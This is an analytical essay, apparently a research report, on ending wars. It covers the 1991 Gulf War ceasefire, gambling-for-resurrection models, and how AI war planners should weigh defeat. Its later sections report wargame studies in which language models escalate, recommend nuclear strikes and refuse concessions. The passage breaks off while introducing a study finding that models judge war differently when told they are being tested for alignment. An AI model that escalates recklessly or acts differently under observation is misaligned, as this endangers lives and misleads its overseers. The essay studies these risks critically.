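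That evening, however, the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told reporters that "the gate is closed" and suggested that most of the Guard was trapped. This contradicted the belief that the Guard was safely across the river, but either belief made another day of fighting seem less useful. The ground attack could not reach troops who had already crossed, and any who were trapped would have to give up their tanks anyway.

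The magazine also blames the Army for accidentally shielding the Guard from air attack. On February 27 the Army's corps commanders extended the zone in which aircraft could strike only under a controller's direction far ahead of their own troops. Strike sorties in the five areas that held most of the Guard fell from 161 on February 25 to 54 on February 27. The magazine's publisher is an association that supports the US Air Force, so the emphasis on Army mistakes is unsurprising, but the sortie counts come from an official postwar survey.

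### Who advised Bush to stop

| Saudi time | Event |
|---|---|
| Feb 27, 6 p.m. | VII Corps pauses to regroup for a final attack in the morning |
| 9 p.m. | Schwarzkopf tells reporters that his forces have accomplished their mission |
| 10:30 p.m. | General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calls from the Oval Office and asks whether there is any military reason not to stop |
| 11 p.m. | Schwarzkopf tells his commanders to expect a halt at 5 a.m. |
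| Feb 28, by 3 a.m. | General Powell moves the halt to 8 a.m.; Schwarzkopf orders the attack to resume until then |
| 5 a.m. | Bush announces the halt |
| 8 a.m. | The halt takes effect |

General Powell advised Bush that the coalition was "within the window of success" and that the world would now see further attacks as "killing for the sake of killing". Kurdistan 24's *Pulling Punches* reports that Powell worried about the "highway of death", where aircraft had struck Iraqi columns fleeing Kuwait. Kaplan and Kristol recount that Secretary of State James Baker argued that the coalition had achieved its aims.

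A month later Schwarzkopf told David Frost that he had recommended continuing the attack. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that Schwarzkopf had raised no objection, and Bush said his advisers had been in "total agreement", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Cheney and Bush Dispute Schwarzkopf on War's End". Both accounts may be partly right. On February 27 Schwarzkopf told General Powell he wanted to attack the next day and drive to the sea, but when he learned that Bush intended to stop, he said he had no problem with it.

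The form of General Powell's question may explain the change. John Yeosock, who commanded the US Army's part of the ground forces, had told Schwarzkopf that afternoon that he needed another 24 hours to finish the Guard. The stopping rule requires this kind of estimate, but General Powell asked instead for a reason to object to a halt that the president already favoured. Officials could make the same mistake by asking a planner whether there is a problem with their decision, instead of asking what another day would gain and lose.

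Washington wanted to require Iraqi soldiers to leave their equipment behind and walk north. By his later account, Schwarzkopf warned General Powell before the halt took effect that nobody could enforce this and that Republican Guard tanks would drive away over pontoon bridges. Washington accepted that risk.

Concern for the lives of Iraqi soldiers also influenced the decision. Cheney, like General Powell, wanted to avoid killing beyond what was needed to meet the objectives. The directive required forces to limit coalition casualties and harm to civilians, but it did not mention Iraqi soldiers' lives. A planner that considered only the harms listed in the directive would have given those lives no weight.

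### What got away

Gordon and Trainor (1994) report that nearly half of the Republican Guard's T-72 tanks escaped. Bernard Trainor, a retired Marine general, later said that two-thirds of Guard units had escaped, according to Kurdistan 24. Both figures can be right, since a unit can escape after losing many of its tanks. Kaplan and Kristol, who criticise the halt, count three largely intact divisions. The rest of the Iraqi army did far worse. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, US Central Command estimated by March 3 that the coalition had destroyed or captured 3,300 tanks and taken 80,000 prisoners.

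Another day of fighting would not have destroyed everything that escaped. Some Guard infantry had probably left already, and the ground attack was pushing Iraqi armour back along its line of retreat without cutting it off. Basra also offered the Iraqis some shelter, because the US Army did not want to fight in the city. But the gain would probably not have been small. In a VII Corps attack launched two hours before the halt, one division destroyed about 100 tanks and armoured personnel carriers.

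The escaped forces helped crush the Shiite and Kurdish uprisings that followed, but Saddam had other troops and might have won without them. By October 1994 Iraq was threatening Kuwait again, with about 30 divisions and 2,200 tanks. Even so, Eisenstadt's *Iraq's Military Capabilities* (1994) judged its forces much smaller and weaker than in 1991.

### Terms improvised after the halt

When Bush announced the halt, he demanded that Iraq comply with all twelve UN resolutions, free its prisoners and reveal where it had laid mines, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. But the two sides had not agreed on a line between their armies or on whether Iraqi tanks could keep moving. On March 2, two days after the halt, an American division met an Iraqi column retreating near a causeway west of Basra. After some of the Iraqis opened fire, the division destroyed about 200 vehicles.

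Schwarzkopf met Iraqi generals at Safwan airfield, just inside Iraq, on March 3. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Cease Fire Discussions with Iraqis at Safwan Airfield* (1996) shows how much remained undecided. The Security Council had passed a resolution on the terms only the night before. Schwarzkopf had drawn a separation line on a map based on his own troops' positions, and he told the Iraqis that he did not know where theirs were. The chief Iraqi delegate, Sultan Hashim Ahmad, took the map away to check.

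Ahmad also asked to use helicopters to carry officials, because the roads and bridges were unusable. Schwarzkopf said that military helicopters could fly over any part of Iraq where coalition troops were not present. *Iraq's Real Coup* (Mylroie, 1992) quotes the transcript, in which Ahmad asked whether this included armed helicopters and Schwarzkopf said it did. A British minister later told Parliament that the talks had put no limit on helicopters (Hansard, 1991).

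Iraq then used helicopter gunships against the rebels, and the Institute for Palestine Studies records that on March 13 Bush called this a violation of the ceasefire. Baker said helicopters should be used only for logistics, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Military Warns Iraq to Keep Its Jets Grounded*. But Schwarzkopf said his instructions were to take no action against armed helicopters, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. A planner monitoring compliance would have recorded no violation under the terms agreed at Safwan but a serious one under Bush's later statement.

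### Three stopping rules on the same night

The ceasefire decision looks different under each of three possible stopping rules: stop when Kuwait is free, stop when the coalition has destroyed the Republican Guard, or stop when another day of fighting would do more harm than good.

| Rule | Facts it needs | Advice on the evening's reports | Advice on what is known now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait is free | Whether Iraqi troops still hold any of Kuwait | Stop | Stop |
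| The Guard is destroyed | Where the Guard is and how much of its equipment still works | Stop if most of it is trapped and must abandon its tanks | Continue |
| Another day costs more than it gains | Whether the escape routes are open, what another day would destroy and what that is worth | Stop | Depends on the value of destroying the Guard |

The Kuwait rule is the easiest to check, and a false report about the Republican Guard cannot affect it, but it can leave the enemy able to invade again. It also needs a precise definition. A planner that waited for the legitimate government to return would have continued the war for another two weeks, because Kuwait's emir did not return until March 14.

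The Guard rule needs a threshold as well as a location. If nearly half of the T-72s escaped, the coalition had destroyed or captured just over half, which would satisfy a threshold of 50 percent but not 80 percent. A high threshold might also have led the coalition into Basra or across the Euphrates, although commanders had no serious plan to send ground forces north of the river.

The cost rule depends most on forecasts. Suppose Washington valued the destruction of the Guard's remaining armour at 10 and the harm from another day of fighting at 2. Suppose also that another day would destroy 40 percent of the armour if the escape routes were open, but gain nothing if they were closed, because the Iraqis would have to abandon it. If Washington thought there was a 20 percent chance that the routes were open, the expected gain would be:

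0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8

The planner should then stop. If Schwarzkopf's warning raised the chance of open routes to 90 percent, the gain would be 3.6 and the planner should fight for another day. But if Washington valued the armour at only 4, another day would gain at most 1.6, and the planner should stop even if the routes were certain to be open.

### Whether the halt came too early

Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that the coalition gave up a chance to destroy the Republican Guard when Iraqi forces were badly exposed and the final attack was only hours away. As a result, it argues, Saddam suppressed the uprisings and emerged stronger. The argument is persuasive that the coalition could have destroyed the Guard's tanks, but it is weaker on Saddam's survival, because nobody knows whether losing them would have brought him down.

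Defenders of the halt can point out that the coalition had freed Kuwait and had never aimed to overthrow the Iraqi government. Turkey and Saudi Arabia had reason to fear a rebel victory on their borders, so a campaign that seemed to lead towards one could have strained the coalition. A collapse in Baghdad might also have required a long American occupation. However, destroying the Guard south of the river would not have committed anyone to marching on Baghdad, though it would have killed many more retreating soldiers, which General Powell and Cheney wanted to avoid.

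Besides attacking for another day or halting unconditionally, the coalition could have stopped on the condition that Iraqi units south of the river stay where they were, and used aircraft against any that moved. This would have kept the tanks within reach while diplomats settled the terms. Enforcing it might have required the same attacks on fleeing columns that the halt was meant to prevent, although a clear warning could have persuaded many units to stay.

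An evaluator can find out whether the termination condition or the information was at fault by applying the same condition again with the correct facts. Under the Kuwait rule, the advice does not change, so anyone who thinks the halt was a mistake must blame the condition for leaving out the Guard. Under the Guard rule with a high threshold, the advice changes from "stop" to "continue", so the false belief that the Guard could not escape was to blame.

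Bad information continued to reach Washington after the halt. Commanders told the White House that American troops had captured a road junction near Safwan, but no ground troops held it. Staff officers had apparently confused attacking it from the air with occupying it. The mistake came to light only when commanders chose Safwan for the talks, and they had to threaten the Iraqi troops there to make them leave. A planner could reduce such errors by recording whether anyone had seen friendly troops at a position before marking an escape route as closed.

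It is harder to blame the halt on bad information alone because Washington heard Schwarzkopf's warning about the pontoon bridges hours before the attack stopped. Bush may have thought that the escaping tanks mattered less than ending the killing, or perhaps nobody reconsidered the decision. An AI planner should recalculate its recommendation when it receives such a warning, and ask officials to confirm the halt if it now recommends another day of fighting.

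## Gambling for resurrection when only victory counts

The coalition's leaders could stop fighting in 1991 without fearing for their jobs, because they were winning. A losing leader who expects to be removed from office if the fighting stops may gamble for resurrection by launching another offensive, even if it is unlikely to succeed. An AI planner has no office to lose, but it will make the same choice if its objective assigns value only to victory.

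### The model of Downs and Rocke

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, built a formal model of the problem with two players, a chief executive and the constituency the executive is supposed to serve, such as the voters. The executive knows more than the voters about how a war is likely to go, and may be more eager for war, or more timid, than they would like. The executive decides whether to fight and whether to continue, and the voters decide whether to keep the executive in office. Because the voters can't tell whether a decision was sensible when the executive made it, they have to judge by how the war turned out.

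Suppose peace is worth 50 to the voters. A leader who likes war could start one that has a 30 percent chance of a result worth 80 and a 70 percent chance of a result worth 35, or 48.5 on average. Starting it carries a 70 percent risk of losing office if the voters remove any leader whose war ends below 50, but no such risk if they remove leaders only for results below 30.

Suppose the war has gone badly. The leader can settle for 35 or order a last offensive with a 10 percent chance of 80 and a 90 percent chance of 10, which is worth 17 on average. The leader settles under the lenient rule but attacks under the strict one, because settling would then mean certain removal. Downs and Rocke's paradox is that the threat of removal that deters reckless wars also prolongs failing ones. It also means that some leaders lose their jobs after making the best decision available and being unlucky.

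*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that a leader may gamble even when everyone has full information. In its model, the leader needs the support of more than half of some group to survive. As the war's result improves, the leader's chance of survival barely changes at first, climbs steeply near the point where half the group is satisfied, and then levels off. With a group of 200, the paper's formula gives a leader about an 8 percent chance of survival after a result of 40 out of 100. An even gamble between 20 and 60 has the same average result but raises that chance to 46 percent. A leader who has 60 would refuse an even gamble between 40 and 80, because it would cut the chance of survival from 92 to 54 percent.

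Generals can face similar pressure. *Rulers and Generals* models a ruler who will dismiss a general for refusing to attack if the ruler thinks the available replacements are more able. The general therefore takes risks that may end in decisive defeat. Staff could unintentionally create the same pressure if they replaced each AI planner that advised restraint after a setback. They would eventually be left with one that recommends attacks.

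### The same choice without a leader

Suppose a planner can recommend either a settlement worth 40, which does not count as victory, or an offensive with a 5 percent chance of victory, which is worth 100, and a 95 percent chance of an outcome worth nothing. The offensive is worth 5 on average. If the planner maximizes the probability of victory, the offensive scores 0.05 and the settlement scores 0, so it recommends the offensive. It would do the same if the settlement were worth 99. In effect, the planner has the same incentive as a leader facing strict voters, except that only total victory is good enough.

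A third plan makes the fault clearer. If A holds its front while it negotiates, it has a 4 percent chance of victory and otherwise gets the settlement:

0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 40 = 42.4

The planner still prefers the offensive because it raises the probability of winning from 4 percent to 5 percent, even though it lowers expected value by 37.4 points.

Even a target in a language model's instructions may encourage this kind of thinking. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that telling models to set a target in simulated gambling games increased gambling-related language in every model tested. After a loss, the models tended to adopt a new reference point and use it to justify a more aggressive choice. One category of gambling-related language, raising one's goals, almost restates the instruction, but the increase also appeared under a coding scheme that left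 goals out. These experiments are much weaker evidence of how models would plan a war than of how they explain small bets.

### Why bad odds favour large bets

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how to gamble when only reaching a goal matters. Take a gambler who has 50, wants 100, and always bets the same amount at even money. If n is the number of such bets that 50 would cover, the chance of reaching 100 before going broke is:

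1 ÷ (1 + (chance of losing a bet ÷ chance of winning it)^n)

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 100 if each bet wins 40% of the time | If each bet wins 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 60% |
| 25 | 31% | 69% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | About 1 in 640 million | Almost 100% |

At the bad odds, each bet loses a fifth of the stake on average, and those losses add up over a long series of small bets. The best strategy is what Dubins and Savage called bold play, which is to bet everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. In the notation of Schweinsberg's *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, a gambler who holds a fraction f of the goal bets the smaller of f and 1 − f. At good odds, the smallest bets are best if there is no time limit, according to *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011). A deadline can force larger bets even at good odds.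 Researchers have also given language models deadlines in simulated crises.

A gambler facing the bad odds would do better to go home with the 50. Betting all 50 at once leaves 40 on average, and betting 10 at a time until reaching 100 or going broke leaves about 12. But a gambler who cares only about reaching 100 places no value on the 50, and so keeps playing.

Dividing the money among simultaneous bets does not help at bad odds either. *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (2020) proves that a single bet is best when each bet has at most an even chance and more than half of the total stake must win. If three equal attacks each have a 40 percent chance and two must succeed, the overall chance of success is 35 percent, compared with 40 percent for a single attack using all the forces.

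These theorems fit war only loosely. Schweinsberg notes that Dubins found bold play may not be best when the chance of winning a bet depends on how much the gambler has left, and an army that has lost its reserves usually fights the next battle at worse odds. The theorems still explain why a planner that values only victory may commit more as its prospects get worse, but they do not prove that one great offensive is a losing army's best chance of victory.

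### How Go programs play when they are losing

Go is a board game in which two players compete for territory, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo chose its moves to maximise its probability of winning. In March 2016 it played a fourth game against the champion Lee Sedol, having won the first three. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* describes a brilliant move by Lee, the 78th of the game, and a mistake by AlphaGo on the next. AlphaGo's network still put its chance of winning at around 70 percent, and the estimate did not collapse until move 87, according to tweets by Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo played several strange moves once it was behind, and eventually resigned.

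9to5Google reported an explanation from Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University. When all the reasonable moves are unlikely to win, the program chooses moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds exactly the right reply. Against a champion, these moves usually fail and leave the program further behind, but a bigger defeat counts the same in Go.

To save computing time, the designers of DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, had it resign training games once its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5 percent of the games it resigned. To measure this error, they turned resignation off in a tenth of the games and let the program play them to the end.

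KataGo, an open-source Go program, also gives some value to the score. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that its objective counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, then adds a term for the margin. That term is capped, so KataGo gains little by chasing an unlikely landslide. For most of the main training run, the term ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. Moving from certain defeat to certain victory is worth 2, so the whole range of possible scores is worth no more than 40 percentage points of winning probability. A war planner with the same objective could still refuse an excellent settlement in favor of an offensive with an even chance of victory.

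The comparison with war holds only for the objective. AlphaGo had no career to protect and played wildly when behind because it was maximising its chance of winning. But Go players can't end a game early by agreeing to divide the board, they can both see every stone, and nobody dies when a desperate move fails. AlphaGo Zero's designers could also play out resigned games to learn which ones it would have won. A government that stops a war never learns what another year would have brought, so nobody could check a "5 percent error rate" for ending wars.

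### Comparing the remedies

A designer could change the objective so that it values every outcome, limit the risk of a disastrous loss, penalise plans with widely varying results, or require officials to review the plan when its chance of success is low. The table applies these remedies to three choices. In each, the gamble brings 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The floor, which limits the risk of disastrous loss, allows at most a 20 percent chance of a result below 10. Under aversion to variance, a plan's score is its average result minus half the standard deviation. Officials review a victory-only planner's plan when its chance of success is below 20 percent.

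| Remedy | 40 for certain, or a 5% chance of 100 | 40 for certain, or a 45% chance of 100 | Certain destruction, or an 8% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (victory only) | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Graded outcomes | Settle (40 against 5) | Gamble (45 against 40) | Gamble (8 against 0) |
| Floor on losses | Settle | Settle | Both options forbidden |
| Aversion to variance | Settle (40 against −6) | Settle (40 against 20) | Accept destruction (0 against −6) |
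| Required review | Officials decide | Gamble | Officials decide |

Grading outcomes corrects the original mistake by giving the settlement its real value. But the second choice has a 55 percent chance of leaving A with nothing, and a government might reasonably refuse that risk for an average gain of 5.

A floor can prevent this only if it limits the chance of disaster directly. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies how to reach a target before entering a "cemetery", a set of states the system must avoid. A planner with this objective would treat national collapse as just another failure to win, so it would still choose the 5 percent offensive over the settlement, which never reaches the target.

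Aversion to variance also penalises a chance of doing better. A plan that guaranteed at least 40, with a 10 percent chance of 100, would average 46 but score only 37. The planner would therefore choose a settlement worth 40, even though the plan could not turn out worse.

The review depends on the planner's estimate, which may be wrong when a review is most needed. A review triggered by AlphaGo's estimate would not have started at move 79. An enemy may also look for positions that the planner misjudges. KataGo's network estimates its win rate from the current position, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat it that succeeded. Officials should also require a review after observable events, such as a failed offensive or losses far above the forecast.

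### Germany's offensives in 1918

By the start of 1918, Russia had left the war and Germany could move dozens of divisions to the west. It had to use them soon, because American troops were on their way. Germany had already gambled in 1917 on unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the war, according to Goemans and Fey.

Erich Ludendorff, who ran the German army with Hindenburg, attacked on March 21. He massed his forces for a breakthrough and used new assault tactics. Goemans and Fey list both concentrating troops and trying something new as ways leaders can increase risk. The Germans advanced up to 40 miles but stopped short of the rail hub of Amiens on April 5, after about 240,000 casualties. Ludendorff launched four more major offensives by mid-July. The Allies then counterattacked, and Germany signed an armistice in November.

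In February, Prince Max of Baden had asked Ludendorff what would happen if the attack failed. Ludendorff reportedly answered that Germany would then have to perish. This sounds like a victory-only objective, but it doesn't prove that he was gambling to save himself. A state that expects to be much weaker in a year also has a reason to attack now. Evidence on the fates of losing leaders can help assess whether Ludendorff had a personal motive.

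Suppose Germany valued victory at 100, a compromise that gave up Belgium at 40, and defeat at 0. If the offensives had a 25 percent chance of success, a planner with graded outcomes would have advised Germany to seek the compromise. But Hindenburg saw little difference between defeat and large concessions. He might have valued the compromise at 10, in which case the same planner would have advised an attack. The Allies might also have refused the compromise, since in January the British prime minister and the American president had publicly demanded much more than the restoration of Belgium.

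A limit on losses would have ruled out the offensives and probably also waiting for the Americans, leaving only negotiation. Aversion to variance might have favoured waiting, because a slow defeat is fairly predictable.

A review would have been most useful after April 5, when the first attack had plainly failed to take Amiens and four offensives were still to come. Before that attack, the planner's forecast might have been too hopeful to trigger a review. But a required review does little good if the people who ordered the gamble can dismiss the reviewer. When the foreign secretary, Richard von Kühlmann, tried to reopen the question on June 24 by telling the Reichstag that military decisions alone could hardly end the war, Hindenburg and Ludendorff had him removed within weeks.

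### When defeat means annihilation

Sometimes a desperate gamble is right. In October 1943 about 600 Jewish prisoners remained at Sobibor, a Nazi extermination camp in occupied Poland. They had strong evidence that the SS would kill them all when it closed the camp. That summer the SS had brought workers from another camp, Bełżec, to Sobibor and shot them, and the Sobibor prisoners found warning notes in their clothes. On October 14 the prisoners killed several guards and broke out. About 300 escaped, and about 50 survived the war. The SS killed those who had stayed behind.

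The prisoners' choice resembles the last column of the table, although the revolt was not a war. Roughly 8 percent of them survived, and none would have survived by waiting. The revolt was not strictly gambling for resurrection, because its average result was also better than that of waiting. A planner with graded outcomes would therefore have supported it. When every option breaches the floor, the planner needs an extra rule, such as choosing the plan with the lowest chance of destruction (here 92 percent against 100). A planner with a strong aversion to variance would have recommended waiting for certain death, and a review that blocked action until somebody answered could have had the same effect.

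However, an exception for annihilation gives losing leaders an obvious excuse to keep fighting. Hindenburg's view of defeat would have qualified, although Germany survived as a state after 1918 and lost only about 13 percent of its European territory. The prisoners at Sobibor, by contrast, had evidence of what their captors did to people who could no longer resist. A planner should require such evidence before applying the exception, and someone who would keep their position after a defeat should judge that evidence.

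## Whether language models concede or stop in simulated wars

Even after giving a planner a sensible objective, a designer may not know how the language model inside it will act in a losing war. The closest evidence comes from games in which language models play the leaders of states in conflict. In one recent tournament, no model made any concessions.

### Payne's crisis game

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games as leaders of nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

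Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had ranked from complete surrender (−95) through a return to the starting line (0) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw a description of each action but not its number.

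No player chose any of the eight available concessions, which included a symbolic gesture of restraint, a proposal for a ceasefire and a withdrawal to 50 kilometres behind the border. The mildest action players chose was the return to the starting line, which they took 45 times, or 6.9 percent of all actions taken.

Some of those 45 moves may have been concessions in effect. Under the description given to the models, "all forces return to pre-crisis positions", so a player that had taken land would give it back. Payne classifies the action as "status quo" and does not report who chose it. At least one of the moves was an opening move by Claude, when there was no captured land to return.

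Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, a short summary of the study, that losing models "escalated or died trying". This describes GPT-5.2 less well than the others. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, mostly while keeping its own moves restrained. When it played itself, one side slowly lost ground for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The final balance was 0.48 points, and a complete victory required 5. That looks much like a frozen conflict, though the rules required a winner. A planner that played this way would tolerate a gradual defeat but never propose a settlement.

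The models were not much better at stopping while ahead. Payne found that they more often pressed forward than recognised when to stop, although Claude once decided to consolidate its gains with steady conventional pressure and avoid overreaching.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. After each turn, the player with the higher-ranked action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. The game ended when one side led by 5 points, when one side surrendered, when both chose all-out nuclear war, or when time ran out, in which case the side with more territory won.

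If both players propose a ceasefire on the same turn, the gap between their moves is zero, so no territory changes hands and the game continues. If one proposes a ceasefire while the other attacks, the proposer loses territory. Payne's list of endings does not include an agreement. A concession could save a player some troops, because milder moves cause fewer losses, but it could not end the war unless it was a surrender.

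The list of actions also left out most real settlements. A player could withdraw or propose a ceasefire, but had no action for splitting the territory 60 to 40 or trading land for a guarantee. Players could describe such a deal in the public statement they made with each move, but no rule would have put it into effect. Pozniak and Sania warn that multiple-choice moves can mislead researchers who use them to measure diplomatic judgement as a whole, although such moves can work for narrower tasks.

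Players who were behind often gained by fighting on. Those at least half a point behind improved their position on 57 of 108 turns. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 and had won outright by turn 7. A player that was ahead could not protect its lead by signing an agreement. In one 12-turn game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 and still lost.

Payne's briefings also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, he told players that weakness would cause "a cascade of defections" to the rival. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership, and in a third, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. All seven scenarios described yielding or failure as a disaster, and none gave a compromise any value.

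With these rules and briefings, refusing to concede was close to the best way to play, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models would reject a good offer. It is still a warning, because a real government's instructions in a crisis might read much like Payne's. No humans played the game, so there is no way to tell whether they would have conceded more.

The simulation's accidents do not explain the missing concessions, because they never changed a move as mild as a concession. When a player chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the software would replace the move with one up to three steps higher. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could raise a move but never lower it. They occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, so they make the players look more aggressive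 than they were.

### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The other nine could run for up to 40.

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's median peak action | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini's average action | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
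| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its play much. Its typical peak escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening enemy cities and giving a last warning before striking them.

GPT-5.2 won one contest, over mineral deposits, after escalating on the last turn. It was behind and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne had told both players that whoever held more territory at the deadline would take everything, with no partial victory. The deadline determined when GPT-5.2 escalated, but it escalated because of the all-or-nothing prize. Such a prize makes a desperate gamble the best choice for a losing player, as it is for any planner that values only victory.

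Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, because he used four scenarios for the games with deadlines and three others for the open-ended games. In some earlier rounds, which come closer to a fair test, GPT-5.2 played the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline and stayed restrained, even though it was told in its briefing that survival depended on attacking. Payne gives no figures for those rounds.

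The samples are also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, chance would produce a split as lopsided as 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 about 6 percent of the time. Its peak actions are stronger evidence, because the lowest peak with a deadline (450) equals the highest without one. Accidents raised two of the deadline peaks to 1,000, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Using the chosen moves instead lowers the median from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

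The finding about concessions comes from the same 21 games. If each game counts as one independent trial, seeing no concessions is compatible with a true concession rate as high as 13 percent. Payne expected newer versions to replace these models soon, and they have. He has published his code and results, so other researchers can rerun the games.

### Players that set their own goals

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from a different game. League and Dawson, analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals and wrote their own moves, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players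 again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

The change of goal is the most obvious explanation. An order to settle a dispute "on its terms" leaves as little room for compromise as a demand for unconditional surrender. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the difference could be due to chance. They also cannot say why their players were so much calmer than Payne's, because Payne's had both a set goal and a fixed list of moves, while theirs at first had neither.

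The calmer games are weak evidence that models will concede. They began with a crisis and the players avoided a war, so they did not have to end one. League and Dawson also do not describe what either side gave up.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the idea that stated goals matter. It compared 214 national security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Some runs left out the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to a carrier group and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models became less likely to hold fire. All three models are now old, but a planner's designers should not assume that listing restraint among its goals will make it restrained, particularly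 if restraint comes last.

### Whether the training data is to blame

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the behaviour to the models' training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Far less has been written on how to end a war after limited nuclear use, or how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their resolve in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in meetings whose records seldom end up in the training data. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about restraint and ending wars, partly so that future models will learn from it.

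This is plausible, but it does not easily explain League and Dawson's calmer games, whose players presumably learned from much the same books. Models also have the knowledge to write a settlement, since one drafted three for Ukraine when researchers asked. Perhaps the literature on coercion shapes a model's play mainly when the model's goal calls for coercion. Training and goals would then both be causes, and changing either might help.

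*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides some evidence that training matters. Touchent had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state and told them that its leadership expected a win. In one scenario, the state was certain to lose unless it launched a nuclear strike, and its enemy could not retaliate, so a model that held back was accepting defeat. Claude Haiku 4.5 held back in 90 percent of its English runs. GPT-5.2 and four other models never held back.

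Claude Opus 4.6 held back in 10 percent of its English runs but 57 percent of its Japanese ones. It also used the word for defeat in most of the Japanese runs but hardly ever in English. Touchent thinks the difference may come from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which emphasizes the victims. The test covers a single decision with 30 runs per version, but it shows that some models will accept defeat even when told to win. Because results can differ by language, evaluators should test a planner in every language its staff will use.

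### Changing the prompt

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested whether fifty extra words could make a model step back in a wargame, which would show that its reluctance to do so is not fixed. The wargame, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, has eight countries choose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The five models that Rivera's team tested, all now outdated, tended to escalate, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

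Elbaum and Panter reran part of it with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
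| Asking the model to think through ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The lower temperature and the request to think about de-escalation also led the countries to choose more conciliatory actions. Advice about escalation had much less effect than an instruction to plan for de-escalation, so designers may get more from requiring a planner to draft a de-escalation plan each turn than from giving it scholarship on escalation.

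There were only ten runs of each version, with one model, and the game began in peacetime. Escalation still rose over the 14 days under every change. A bigger problem for war termination is that the game doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. A planner that had conceded too rarely would get a better escalation score if a prompt made it accept bad offers as well as good ones, even though it would then be conceding too readily.

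### Whether models behave differently under test

A model may also give different answers when its prompt says it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including successors to all three of Payne's, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The cases varied in chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

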